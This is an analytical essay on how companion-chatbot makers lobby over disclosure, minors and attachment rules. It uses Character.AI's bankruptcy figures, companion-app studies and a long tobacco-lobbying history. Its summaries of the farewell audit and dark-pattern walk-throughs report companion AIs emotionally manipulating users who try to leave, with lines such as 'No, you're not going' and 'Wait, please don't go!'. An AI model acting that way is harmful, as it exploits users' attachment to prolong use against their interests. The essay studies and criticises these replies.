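# How makers of companion and persona AI lobby over the rules that govern them

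## The products, the companies and why they lobby

A companion chatbot is an AI system that can hold human-like conversations, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions. People use these chatbots for friendship, romance, advice or company. Persona AI is an overlapping category of chatbots that speak as a named character with a stable personality, such as an anime figure, a celebrity or a character another user invented. Two of the best-known products are Character.AI, which offers millions of user-created characters, and Replika, which gives each user a single companion to customise.

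The market for companion apps is young. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026), an evaluation of these apps, cites counts of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. It also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly.

Lawmakers have started to regulate these products, and the companies that make them lobby over the rules. Lobbying here means any organised attempt to influence a law or regulation, whether through meetings with legislators, draft wording, testimony, election money or advertising aimed at voters. Trade associations, which companies fund to lobby on their behalf, do much of this work.

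Most of the argument is about three kinds of rule. A disclosure rule requires a company to tell users something, usually that they are talking to an AI. A minors rule imposes a duty or ban only when the user is under a set age, which raises the question of how to estimate or verify a user's age, known as age assurance. An attachment rule limits design features that foster emotional dependence, such as simulated romance, making users feel guilty for leaving, or flattery that prolongs use. How much each rule costs a company depends on how it makes money.

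### How the products earn money

Most companion apps are free to start and charge for extra features. Replika and Kindroid sell subscriptions whose higher tiers add better memory, unlimited messages and sexual content, according to *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a critical study of the platforms. Character.AI charges for memory, faster replies, newer models and ad-free chats. Its subscription costs $9.99 a month, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's court petition against the company. Other apps sell a virtual currency that users spend on items for the character or on extra images, and several carry advertising.

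The most detailed public figures come from the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 protection, which lets a company reorganise or sell itself under US court supervision, and its chief executive swore a declaration the next day. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reported figures from that declaration. Monthly subscription revenue rose from about $0.6 million in January 2024 to $2.8 million in August 2026. Monthly advertising revenue, which began in mid-2025, rose from about $0.5 million to $2.5 million over the 13 months to August 2026. The app had about 12 million monthly users, who spent an average of 120 minutes a day on it. Total revenue of $5.3 million a month came to about 44 cents per user.

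Meanwhile, the company was losing $8–9 million a month, and computing made up 45% of its costs. If that share held in August, computing cost around $6 million that month, more than the app earned. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) describes this as a pressure on companion apps generally, since every conversation adds to computing costs.

These figures suggest that the common claim that companion companies sell time is only partly right. Advertising brings in more money the longer users stay, but under a flat subscription an extra hour of chat earns nothing and adds to the computing bill. A subscription business needs the customer to renew next month, and attachment to a particular character is a strong reason to renew. The apps struggle to keep customers. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp,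 2025) describes session lengths that rival those of games, but also a high rate of customers leaving in the long run.

Engagement can also support a wider business. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* argues that companion platforms feed users' disclosures back into their models, which then prompt users to disclose more. Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI, worth $2.7 billion according to Futurism, brought the company's founders back to Google while the app was struggling to produce revenue.

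How far law and litigation caused Character.AI's bankruptcy is already disputed. The answer matters for lobbying because opponents of regulation can use a bankrupt company as evidence. The company's statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), cites "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that it had faced several lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the app. But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company conceded in its filings that the business was unsustainable even without the legal trouble, which its computing bill also suggests.

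### What happens when a user says goodbye

The best evidence on how companion apps keep their users is the study by De Freitas and colleagues. People close most apps without a word, but some users of companion chatbots say goodbye first. In three sets of chat records, the researchers found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of the most engaged ones. A company can therefore detect when such a user is about to leave.

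The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the app and then send a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two of the researchers sorted them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one form of what the researchers call emotional manipulation. The rate was 13.5% for Chai, 26.5% for Character.AI, 31% for Replika, 57% for Talkie and 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs as a wellness product, produced none. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

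The phrase "1,200 real farewells" in the abstract is slightly overstated, because the apps' replies were real but the users were simulated. The audit also doesn't establish whether anyone intended these messages. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a clinging reply might come from the way a character's creator wrote it, or from fiction in the model's training data, as easily as from a product manager's decision. Flourish produced no such replies in the audit, which shows that a company can build a companion without them.

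To test whether the messages work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a purpose-built companion named Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered each person with either a plain goodbye or one of five replies that copied tactics from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later survey of 1,137 people, the researchers showed each participant one of the replies and asked, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

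| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Effect size for messages (*d*) | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | – | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 97.8 | 3.60 | 1.31 | 43.0 |
| Physical or coercive restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63.3 | 1.59 | 0.61 | 73.8 |
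| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 55.1 | 1.46 | 0.67 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 43.1 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 41.7 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 70.0 |

The statistic *d* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations; researchers conventionally treat 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The increase from 0.23 messages to 3.60 is presumably the basis for the paper's headline claim that engagement rose by "up to 14×". In absolute terms, the increase is about 80 seconds and three or four short messages, from people the researchers were paying to take part. A reply that promises one more thing also more or less invites people to ask what it is.

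Curiosity explained the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply, and anger explained part of the extra typing in all five manipulative conditions. Enjoyment explained none of it. In a hand-coded sample of 250 people who wrote back after one of those replies, 75.4% restated that they were leaving and 42.8% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. A third experiment, with 1,160 participants, found that the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well after 5 or 15 minutes of prior chat. This suggests that the effect does not need a bond, but whether a bond would enlarge it is still unknown. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that it would, because people who are more attached to a companion have more at stake when it simulates distress. Neither a 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot nor a one-off survey can test that prediction.

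The last column of the table suggests that customers would punish a company for crude manipulation by leaving, as opponents of regulation often argue, but not for the most effective tactic. Replies that simulated neediness or physical force raised the intention to quit by 24 to 28 points. The fear-of-missing-out reply kept people longest, yet it did not raise the intention to quit, the wish to warn others or the sense that the company deserved a lawsuit.

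### Five apps from sign-up to cancellation

De Freitas and colleagues looked at single messages, while Rauh and colleagues examined the conversation and everything around it. They started with a list of more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise the character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher followed a script through each app on a factory-reset phone in three stages: signing up, using the free version, and paying for a subscription and then cancelling it. Pairs of researchers annotated the recordings of the second and third stages. They looked mainly for dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer a user's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense.

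Researchers counted 87 dark patterns in how the five apps presented information, 100 in how they arranged choices, and 89 of other kinds. Every app had a substantial number, and many concerned money. Paradot told users it was creating memories, then showed them a sales pitch when they tapped to see them. All five apps used virtual currencies, which make real spending harder to track, and Linky let users gamble theirs on random draws of collectible cards. Three apps gave a daily reward for logging in.

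The apps also used the user's relationship with a character to sell. Three apps scored this "relationship" and unlocked features, in some cases greater "intimacy", as the score rose. Replika placed the companion's avatar behind the subscription screen and had it express pleasure when the user bought something for it. The researchers also recorded 171 instances of design or text that made a character seem human, most often by implying that it had feelings or desires. When the tester typed that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi replied with a message that began "Wait, please don't go!"

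These counts depend on the annotators' judgement. In the open-ended category they disagreed about 12% of instances, twice the average rate, often over whether an ordinary sales technique had gone too far. The walk-throughs cover a new user's first sessions and document the apps' design, but don't measure its effect on users. The apps also differ a good deal. Of 32 annotations for erotic or objectifying content, 24 came from Linky and none from Replika, so a rule against sexual content would affect different companies from a rule against making users feel guilty for leaving. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companions that resist a user's departure, adds that the platforms are still developing ways to charge for interaction, including the dialogue limits its participants described.

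### Why a limit on attachment costs more than a notice

A disclosure rule requires the company to add a line of text, perhaps with a reminder every few hours, but doesn't change the product itself. The character still remembers users, engages in romance and says goodbye as it did before. Most people who download an "AI companion" already know that it is an AI. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure, but Rauh and colleagues doubt that a one-off warning is enough when the business model encourages long, frequent and intimate use.

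An attachment rule can restrict features that companies charge for, while adding a notice takes some weeks of an engineer's time. In earlier research, De Freitas found that about half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). A ban on simulated romance would change the product for all of them. When Replika removed erotic roleplay in 2023, users described something close to grief. If such a rule cost Character.AI a tenth of its August 2026 revenue (the tenth is an invented figure), the company would lose $530,000 a month.

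Some attachment rules would cost companies more than others, however. The farewell study suggests that a narrow ban on characters acting needy when users say goodbye might cost a company very little, since those messages keep people chatting only briefly and make them want to quit the app. Limits on romance, long-term memory or a character's expressions of affection would cost far more. Companies would probably give way on the first kind of rule and fight the second.

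A minors rule falls somewhere between a notice and a limit on attachment, and Character.AI has run something like a trial of one. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November and introduce age assurance, partly in response to questions from regulators (Fortune, 2025). State attorneys general later put minors at 2.1 million of its more than 21 million American accounts, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Advertising revenue kept rising after the change, although the advertising business was only months old and might have grown faster without the change. A minors rule also has a less visible effect on adults, who may give up on the product if they have to prove their age.

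The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a lawsuit that Character.AI's characters enticed children in a way that put engagement before their wellbeing. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, described the company's age limit as part of a tradition of media companies regulating themselves and compared it to film and video-game ratings.

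### Specialists and general-purpose firms

Character.AI, Replika and Nomi sell only companionship or character chat, so a law on companion chatbots governs their entire business however a legislature words it. They are also small. Rauh and colleagues cite a projection that all companion apps together would take in about $120 million in 2025. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, but on 2 December 2026 the company announced a winning bid of just over $32 million for its platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale excludes the accounts of users under 18 and still needs the bankruptcy court's approval.

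OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI make general-purpose assistants that some people use as companions. These assistants involve far more money than dedicated companion apps. ChatGPT became the world's highest-earning app in the third quarter of 2026, when users spent $45 billion on in-app purchases across the market, according to Sensor Tower data reported in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026). ChatGPT now also carries advertising, and its share of American digital ad spending rose from under 0.2% to nearly 0.5% within one quarter, which gives OpenAI a modest but growing reason to care how much time people spend on it. Meta and xAI also offer companions or characters of their own. Meta began putting AI characters into its social apps in 2023, and xAI added animated companions to its Grok assistant in 2025.

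A general-purpose firm's first question about any bill is whether it applies to the firm. A bill that defines companion AI by what a system can do, such as sustain a relationship over many sessions, covers ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, while one that defines it by how a company markets the product may not. State legislatures have chosen different definitions. General-purpose firms have much to gain from a carve-out, which is wording that excludes a product or company from a law. Without one, they may have to check ages or monitor conversations across their whole service, even though most of their customers never use it for companionship.

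A company that specializes in companion apps has the opposite interest from a general-purpose AI firm. It cannot expect a law on companion apps to exempt it, and a narrow law would bind it while leaving larger rivals free to offer similar products. It should therefore prefer broad scope and light duties, while general-purpose firms can accept heavy duties if the scope is narrow. This is an inference from their business models, and a firm may decide otherwise to protect its reputation or its relations with a particular governor.

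General-purpose firms have a respectable argument for keeping the rules narrow. De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left assistants such as ChatGPT out of their study, and so did Rauh and colleagues, so neither set of findings applies directly to assistants. The counterargument is that people form attachments to assistants too, however they are marketed. American regulators have not distinguished sharply between assistants and companions. The Federal Trade Commission's 2025 inquiry into chatbots covered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI.

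### Why companies organise and most users do not

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why the few people who bear a policy's costs have good reason to organise, while the many who share its benefits do not. Each member of the larger group stands to gain only a little, and will benefit whether or not they help to win the policy, so most leave the work to others.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an attachment rule would cost one firm $50 million a year and would be worth $5 a year to each of 20 million households, or $100 million in total. Suppose also that lobbying can shift the rule's chances of passing by 10 percentage points. That shift is worth 10% of $50 million to the firm, so it can rationally spend up to $5 million a year on lobbying. The same shift is worth 50 cents to each household. Together the households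 would have reason to spend $10 million, twice as much as the firm, but collecting 50 cents from each of them would cost more than it raised. A household deciding alone would have reason to give even less than 50 cents, because its contribution would not move the odds by anything like 10 points.

The firm's lobbying budget depends on the rule. If a disclosure notice cost the same firm $500,000 a year (also invented), a 10-point shift would be worth $50,000, which does not buy much lobbying. On this reasoning, companies should fight attachment rules far harder than notices, and may well offer a notice to try to avoid a limit. Companies also face Olson's problem among themselves. If ten equal firms shared the $50 million cost, each would have reason to spend $500,000, but each would be tempted to let the other nine pay. Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem by collecting dues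 from all of them.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. He pointed out that the American airline regulator had not admitted a single new major carrier since 1938. Later writers call this capture. With chatbots, it could take the form of a costly duty, such as elaborate age assurance, that a large firm can afford but a start-up cannot. Capture is easier to allege than to prove. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat a caution from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching what one group wanted does not by itself establish that the group captured the regulator. Opponents of regulation also use similar arguments. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*,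 Ball (2025) objects to a central government regulator for the most advanced AI partly on grounds of political economy, and proposes that developers could opt in to private certification in return for protection from some lawsuits.

James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by who bears the cost and who gets the benefit, and expected a different kind of politics in each case. The chatbot examples here do not come from Wilson.

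| | Benefits fall on a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: organised sides fight each other. Example: film studios against chatbot companies over the use of famous characters. | Entrepreneurial politics: a rule passes only if somebody takes up the cause and rouses the public. Example: an attachment rule covering all adults. |
| **Costs spread over many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries get their way quietly. Example: a carve-out that shields a few firms from liability. | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion decides. Example: lessons about AI in public schools. |

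Wilson's scheme helps to explain why rules for minors move through legislatures faster than rules on adults' attachment to chatbots. Parents whose children have died after months of conversation with a chatbot are few, but they care intensely and legislators listen to them. They supply the organised opposition that Olson's diffuse majority cannot. Attached adult users complicate the scheme, since some of them defend their chatbots and side with the companies.

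Companies and campaigners can also end up on the same side. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described the pattern in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drink, and they gave politicians a moral reason to act. Bootleggers had a financial reason to keep these laws because the stores were their competition. In the chatbot debate, child-safety groups could be the Baptists. The bootleggers might be firms that sell age-checking software, or a large developer that can comply more cheaply than its rivals. The existence of such a coalition is little evidence of whether a rule is good, since the campaigners may be right.

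In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, rather than buying votes, as is usually assumed. Legislators have little time and few staff, so lobbyists supply research, draft text, political intelligence and arguments. This help works like a subsidy because it lets sympathetic legislators do more on an issue than they otherwise could, without changing anyone's mind. It should matter most in state legislatures, where many members are part-time and a bill that arrives already drafted saves weeks of work.

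Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture, in which industry swamps officials with information, in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Contrary to the theory, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. The study covers written comments to federal agencies, which anyone can read. The subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe goes to legislators, mostly in private, so the two accounts can both be true. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier work in which well-resourced businesses had more influence than others on final rules, so businesses that cite less research do not necessarily have less influence.

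*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper's study of corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, concludes that business usually prevails when voters are not paying attention, because legislators then defer to its expertise. That advantage shrinks when an issue draws public attention. A single chatbot bill contains both kinds of issue. A teenager's death brings news coverage to the bill's main duty, but not to the definition of a companion chatbot or the question of whether a company must actually know that a user is a minor before its duties begin. If Culpepper is right, companies will accept the main duty and concentrate their lobbying on the definitions.

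The strongest evidence that money does not simply buy laws comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. It followed 98 issues, chosen at random from those on which lobbyists were active in Washington, and compared each side's resources with the outcome over four years. Money predicted the outcome poorly, partly because rich and poor groups often fought as allies, which made the two sides' resources more equal than one would guess. The larger reason was that policy on most of the issues did not change, so the side defending it won by default.

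That finding needs care here because existing policy already reflects who had power when legislators made it, and a sample of live issues omits those that lobbying kept off the agenda. For most of the companion industry's short life, the status quo was also an absence of specific rules, so a company that only wanted to stop a bill had the easier task. A blocked bill is therefore weak evidence of a lobby's power. Cases where companies needed lawmakers to act are better evidence, such as when they sought pre-emption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject.

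## Tobacco: doubt, warning labels and youth programmes

In 1964 a federal agency was about to require a blunt health warning on every American cigarette pack and advertisement. To stop the agency, the cigarette companies needed Congress to pass a new law, which it did in 1965.

Researchers can study this campaign through the tobacco companies' internal papers, which lawsuits in the 1990s forced them to release. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) puts the archive at more than 14 million documents and the publications based on it at over 800. Chatbot companies have released nothing on that scale, so any comparison is between private tobacco memos and mostly public statements about chatbots.

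### Research as a reason to wait

By the early 1950s, experiments on mice and surveys of patients were linking smoking with lung cancer. On 4 January 1954 the main cigarette companies responded with a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (TIRC, 1954), which announced a joint research body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (TIRC). The advertisement ran in 448 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million Americans. Its sponsors, who included tobacco growers and warehouse owners, denied there was any proof that smoking caused lung cancer and said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", with advice from scientists who had no interest in the industry.

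Some of the signatories may have meant it. A lawyer who represented the industry recalled that many of its officials in 1953 expected the cancer findings to collapse. But that year Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist reported after a tour of researchers in the United States and Canada that all but one of the people the visitors met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. Until 1999, the companies continued to deny publicly that this had been proved.

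TIRC rarely funded research on whether smoking causes cancer. The companies chose its advisory board, whose first chairman testified in 1960 that TIRC had conducted no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. When researchers surveyed the scientists it funded in 1989, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. An industry can therefore benefit from research without corrupting the results, by funding sound work on the biology of cancer, citing it as a sign of good faith, and asking legislators to wait until the question is settled.

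Tobacco companies also paid researchers, developed studies and even created their own journals, according to Smith and McDaniel's (2016) commentary on Ulucanlar and colleagues' paper. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that many of these methods began in the sugar industry and that tobacco companies adopted them in the 1950s.

Tobacco companies still publish a lot of research. In *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024) counted 575 articles with a tobacco-industry author in 2021, more than in any earlier year. Most of this literature is on subjects such as chemistry, toxicology and agriculture, and China's state tobacco company contributed to nearly a third of it. This count can't measure how much of the research is biased.

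### Accepting a weak label to stop a strong one

In January 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the US government's chief public health officer, concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then alarmed the tobacco companies by issuing a rule that would require every pack and advertisement from 1965 to state that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

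The companies lobbied Congress to intervene and distributed brochures about tobacco's importance to the economy and to tax revenue. In *When Cigarette Warning Labels Led to a Crackdown on Smoking* (Friedman, 2025), the historian Sarah Milov explained that they preferred Congress because it was friendlier to them than the agencies were. The FTC postponed its rule at Congress's request, and in July 1965 Congress replaced it with the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act. The House had wanted to bar the FTC permanently from requiring warnings in advertisements, but the final version barred it for four years. When the ban expired, Congress passed a second law.

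| | FTC rule of 1964 | 1965 Act | 1969 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning on packs** | Smoking is dangerous and may cause death from cancer | Smoking "may be hazardous to your health" | Smoking "is dangerous" |
| **Advertising** | Same warning as on packs | No authority could require a warning for four years | Ban on radio and television advertising |
| **State powers** | Left alone | States could not require their own health statements on packs or in advertisements | States could not restrict cigarette advertising on health grounds |

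The Schaffer Library of Drug Policy quotes a *New York Times* editorial that called the 1965 Act "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation". Allan Brandt, another historian Friedman interviewed, agrees that the rules were very weak. But he thinks they showed that Congress could regulate a powerful industry, and that they helped start the movement that later won smoking bans.

Companies could also use the label in court. *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (2020), a study of secret business records from 1964, traces their interest in it as a legal defence to the days after the Surgeon General's report. A jury might decide that a smoker who had seen the warning had accepted the risk. A company could also argue that federal law barred the lawsuit, because a state court that awarded damages for an inadequate warning was in effect requiring a better one.

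The Supreme Court ruled on the second argument in 1992, in Rose Cipollone's case. She had smoked since 1942 and sued three companies before she died of lung cancer. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the 1965 Act stopped legislatures and agencies from prescribing warnings but left smokers free to sue. The broader wording of the 1969 Act blocked any claim that a company should have put stronger warnings in its later advertising. Claims about the companies' research, or about promises they had broken, could go ahead.

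The first argument had already worked well at the trial. According to *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, an article in the *Tulane Law Review*, the jury found in 1988 that Liggett, one of the companies, had failed to warn of the risks before 1966 and that this failure was a cause of Cipollone's death. But the jurors put 80% of the responsibility on Cipollone for choosing to smoke, so her estate recovered nothing on that claim.

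Few voters in 1969 can have noticed the change from "statement" to "requirement or prohibition", but it decided who could sue two decades later. Culpepper would expect business to do best in this kind of quiet drafting. The change also suggests why a company might welcome a disclosure rule for more than its low cost. A notice that a companion is an AI would be worth far more to the company if the same law barred states from limiting the product's design, or if courts treated the notice as proof that users had accepted the risk.

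Even the broadcasting ban benefited the industry. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) explain in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that the Fairness Doctrine, a federal rule on balance in broadcasting, had required stations that ran cigarette advertisements to carry free anti-smoking messages too. Those messages were influencing people more than the advertisements were. Once the advertisements left the air, stations no longer had to carry the messages, and the companies moved their marketing elsewhere.

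### Taking the decision away from town councils

From the 1980s, many of the fights over smoking in restaurants and workplaces took place in towns and counties. Tobacco companies asked state legislatures to intervene, and some passed smoking laws, often mild ones, that barred local councils from going further. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, said in a 1995 interview that the industry could not win locally, where health campaigners knew the councillors personally, but did well in state capitals. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 19 states still had such a law at the end of 2004, and 12 did five years later.

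Ulucanlar and colleagues call this "foreclosing", because it prevents rules that nobody has yet proposed. They also found it in South Carolina, where a policy organisation allied with the industry persuaded legislators and health groups to pledge not to seek tobacco taxes or controls, and in Colorado, where Philip Morris tried to make it harder for citizens to put tobacco measures on the ballot.

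Lower levels of government can still regulate an industry that has blocked federal action, if they keep their powers. Glantz and colleagues write that the tobacco industry blocked federal action on cigarettes that start fires, but no federal law barred the states from acting, and they set fire-safety standards themselves.

### Youth programmes and the adult choice

The companies also offered to help keep children from smoking. In 1982 the Tobacco Institute planned a youth programme, partly to "reverse political trends", according to SourceWatch's *Proposal for an industry youth program*. Two years later the institute published *Helping Youth Decide*, a booklet for parents and teenagers about making "adult decisions". Multinational Monitor's *Smoking Guns I* points out that the booklet contained nothing specific to smoking.

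UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) summarises research by Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz, who used nearly 500 industry documents to trace the purpose of the industry's youth anti-smoking programmes. In the mid-1980s the Tobacco Institute asked its lobbyists to rate the programmes as legislative tools. In 1991 Philip Morris planned to judge its youth initiatives by whether they led to fewer bills restricting its sales and marketing and more laws favouring the industry. The researchers found no sign that any company had studied whether the programmes reduced smoking. The programmes' materials did not discuss addiction, and they often presented smoking as a choice for adults.

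A youth programme with a political purpose could still prevent smoking, so its effect needs separate evidence. *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising on youth smoking-related beliefs* (Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues, 2006) combined television ratings from 75 American media markets with school surveys of 103,172 young people between 1999 and 2002. The study adjusted for differences between individuals and places, for tobacco policies and for other anti-smoking advertising. Company advertisements aimed at young people made little difference to their beliefs or behaviour.

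Advertisements that urged parents to talk to their children did worse. Among students in grades 10 and 12, roughly ages 15 to 18, each additional viewing was associated with 12% higher odds of having smoked in the past 30 days. If 20% of one group smoked, a group with 12% higher odds would have a smoking rate of about 22%. Each additional viewing was also associated with stronger intentions to smoke and a weaker belief that smoking was harmful.

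The evidence that the youth advertisements did no good is stronger than the evidence that the parent advertisements did harm. The researchers used average exposure in each market, so they did not know what each student had watched, and some unmeasured difference between markets could explain a small effect. Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009), in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, followed young people over time. Those who recalled the industry's "Think. Don't Smoke" campaign were more likely to intend to smoke soon, but no more likely to start. Those who recalled "truth", a campaign that attacked the companies' honesty, were less likely to start.

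Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programmes, testified that they aimed to delay smoking until age 18, according to HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking*. Public health campaigns aim to stop people from ever starting. Levy's aim still lets a company sell to adults, as does a chatbot rule that covers only minors. But Character.AI's age limit restricted the company more than a booklet restricted Philip Morris, because it closed the main product to minors who had been using it openly.

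### Speaking as the smoker

Legislators expect a company to defend its profits, so tobacco companies looked for other people to object to regulation. In a 1989 document on the fight over second-hand smoke, Philip Morris staff planned to speak variously as the company, as independent scientists or businesspeople, and "as the smoker". In 1993 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller set up the National Smokers Alliance, which Philip Morris funded and which presented itself as a membership organisation for smokers. Ulucanlar and colleagues identified at least 15 such organisations in the studies they reviewed. The industry gave its allies petition templates, media training, instructions for writing letters and politicians' telephone numbers.

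Many smokers genuinely resented the bans and taxes, but the front groups were misleading because they hid who was paying to organise them.

The companies also recruited organisations that had nothing to do with tobacco. Ulucanlar and colleagues counted more than 50 alliances in which a company took up another group's issue, such as domestic violence with women's organisations or the fairness of sales taxes with trade unions. Some of these allies supported the industry in public, while the companies only wanted others to stay neutral. The Tobacco Institute created a committee in 1983 as an intermediary between the industry and the unions, to spare the unions embarrassment.

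### Why Philip Morris wanted a regulator

In June 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco products. Philip Morris supported the law, while R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand.

Market share explains much of the split. Philip Morris sold about half of the cigarettes in the United States, and limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller company to win over Marlboro smokers. The Act also required approval for new products but exempted those already on the market on 15 February 2007, which favoured the company with the strongest existing brand. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a law that was perfect for public health would have benefited Philip Morris, because it would have tended to preserve the status quo.

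Philip Morris had been preparing for regulation for over a decade. In a 1998 white paper, its lawyers proposed that the government keep smokers informed of the risks and make sure that manufacturers did not add to them. Glantz and colleagues read this as an attempt to shift liability. At the time, the company was also two years into Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan to restore its reputation as a responsible company. Its reputation affected sales because distrust of tobacco companies discouraged people from smoking.

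The final Act left out the measures that would have hurt the company most. The FDA could reduce nicotine in cigarettes, but it could not eliminate nicotine, ban cigarettes or require a prescription for them. The ban on flavourings exempted menthol.

Glantz and colleagues thought health groups had given away too much, but many of those groups supported the Act and had some good reasons to. It repealed the old ban on state and local limits on cigarette advertising and required large graphic warnings, which the industry then fought in court. The episode fits Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists well. It also shows that a market leader may support a fairly strong law if it expects the law to hurt its rivals more.

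### Documents, lawsuits and the settlement

For decades tobacco companies rarely lost a lawsuit. That began to change in 1994, when someone leaked a few thousand internal documents to a tobacco researcher and Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. Other states followed. In these cases the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had read the warning label and accepted the risk, because the plaintiffs were states rather than smokers.

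In 1997 the companies and state attorneys general negotiated a national settlement that Congress had to enact. The Senate bill died in June 1998. A Los Angeles Times editorial (1998) warned that the industry might regret this victory, and noted that it had already agreed to pay $36 billion in other settlements. Four states had made their own agreements by then.

The other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement that November. The largest manufacturers agreed to pay them at least $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The companies gave up cartoon characters, billboards, paid product placement, and most branded merchandise and sponsorship. They also had to release millions of internal documents. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that they had to dissolve the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, the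 renamed TIRC. The settlement also paid for the foundation that ran the "truth" campaign.

In return, the states dropped their claims. The companies passed much of the cost on to smokers through higher prices. Because the annual payments vary with cigarette sales, the states gained a financial interest in the industry's survival.

Lobbying had protected the tobacco companies in legislatures, but a lawsuit does not need a majority vote, and a court can order a company to hand over its files. This gives companies one reason to resist a private right of action, which lets injured people sue under a law. State attorneys general have since sued social media companies too, and Meta reached a settlement in 2026.

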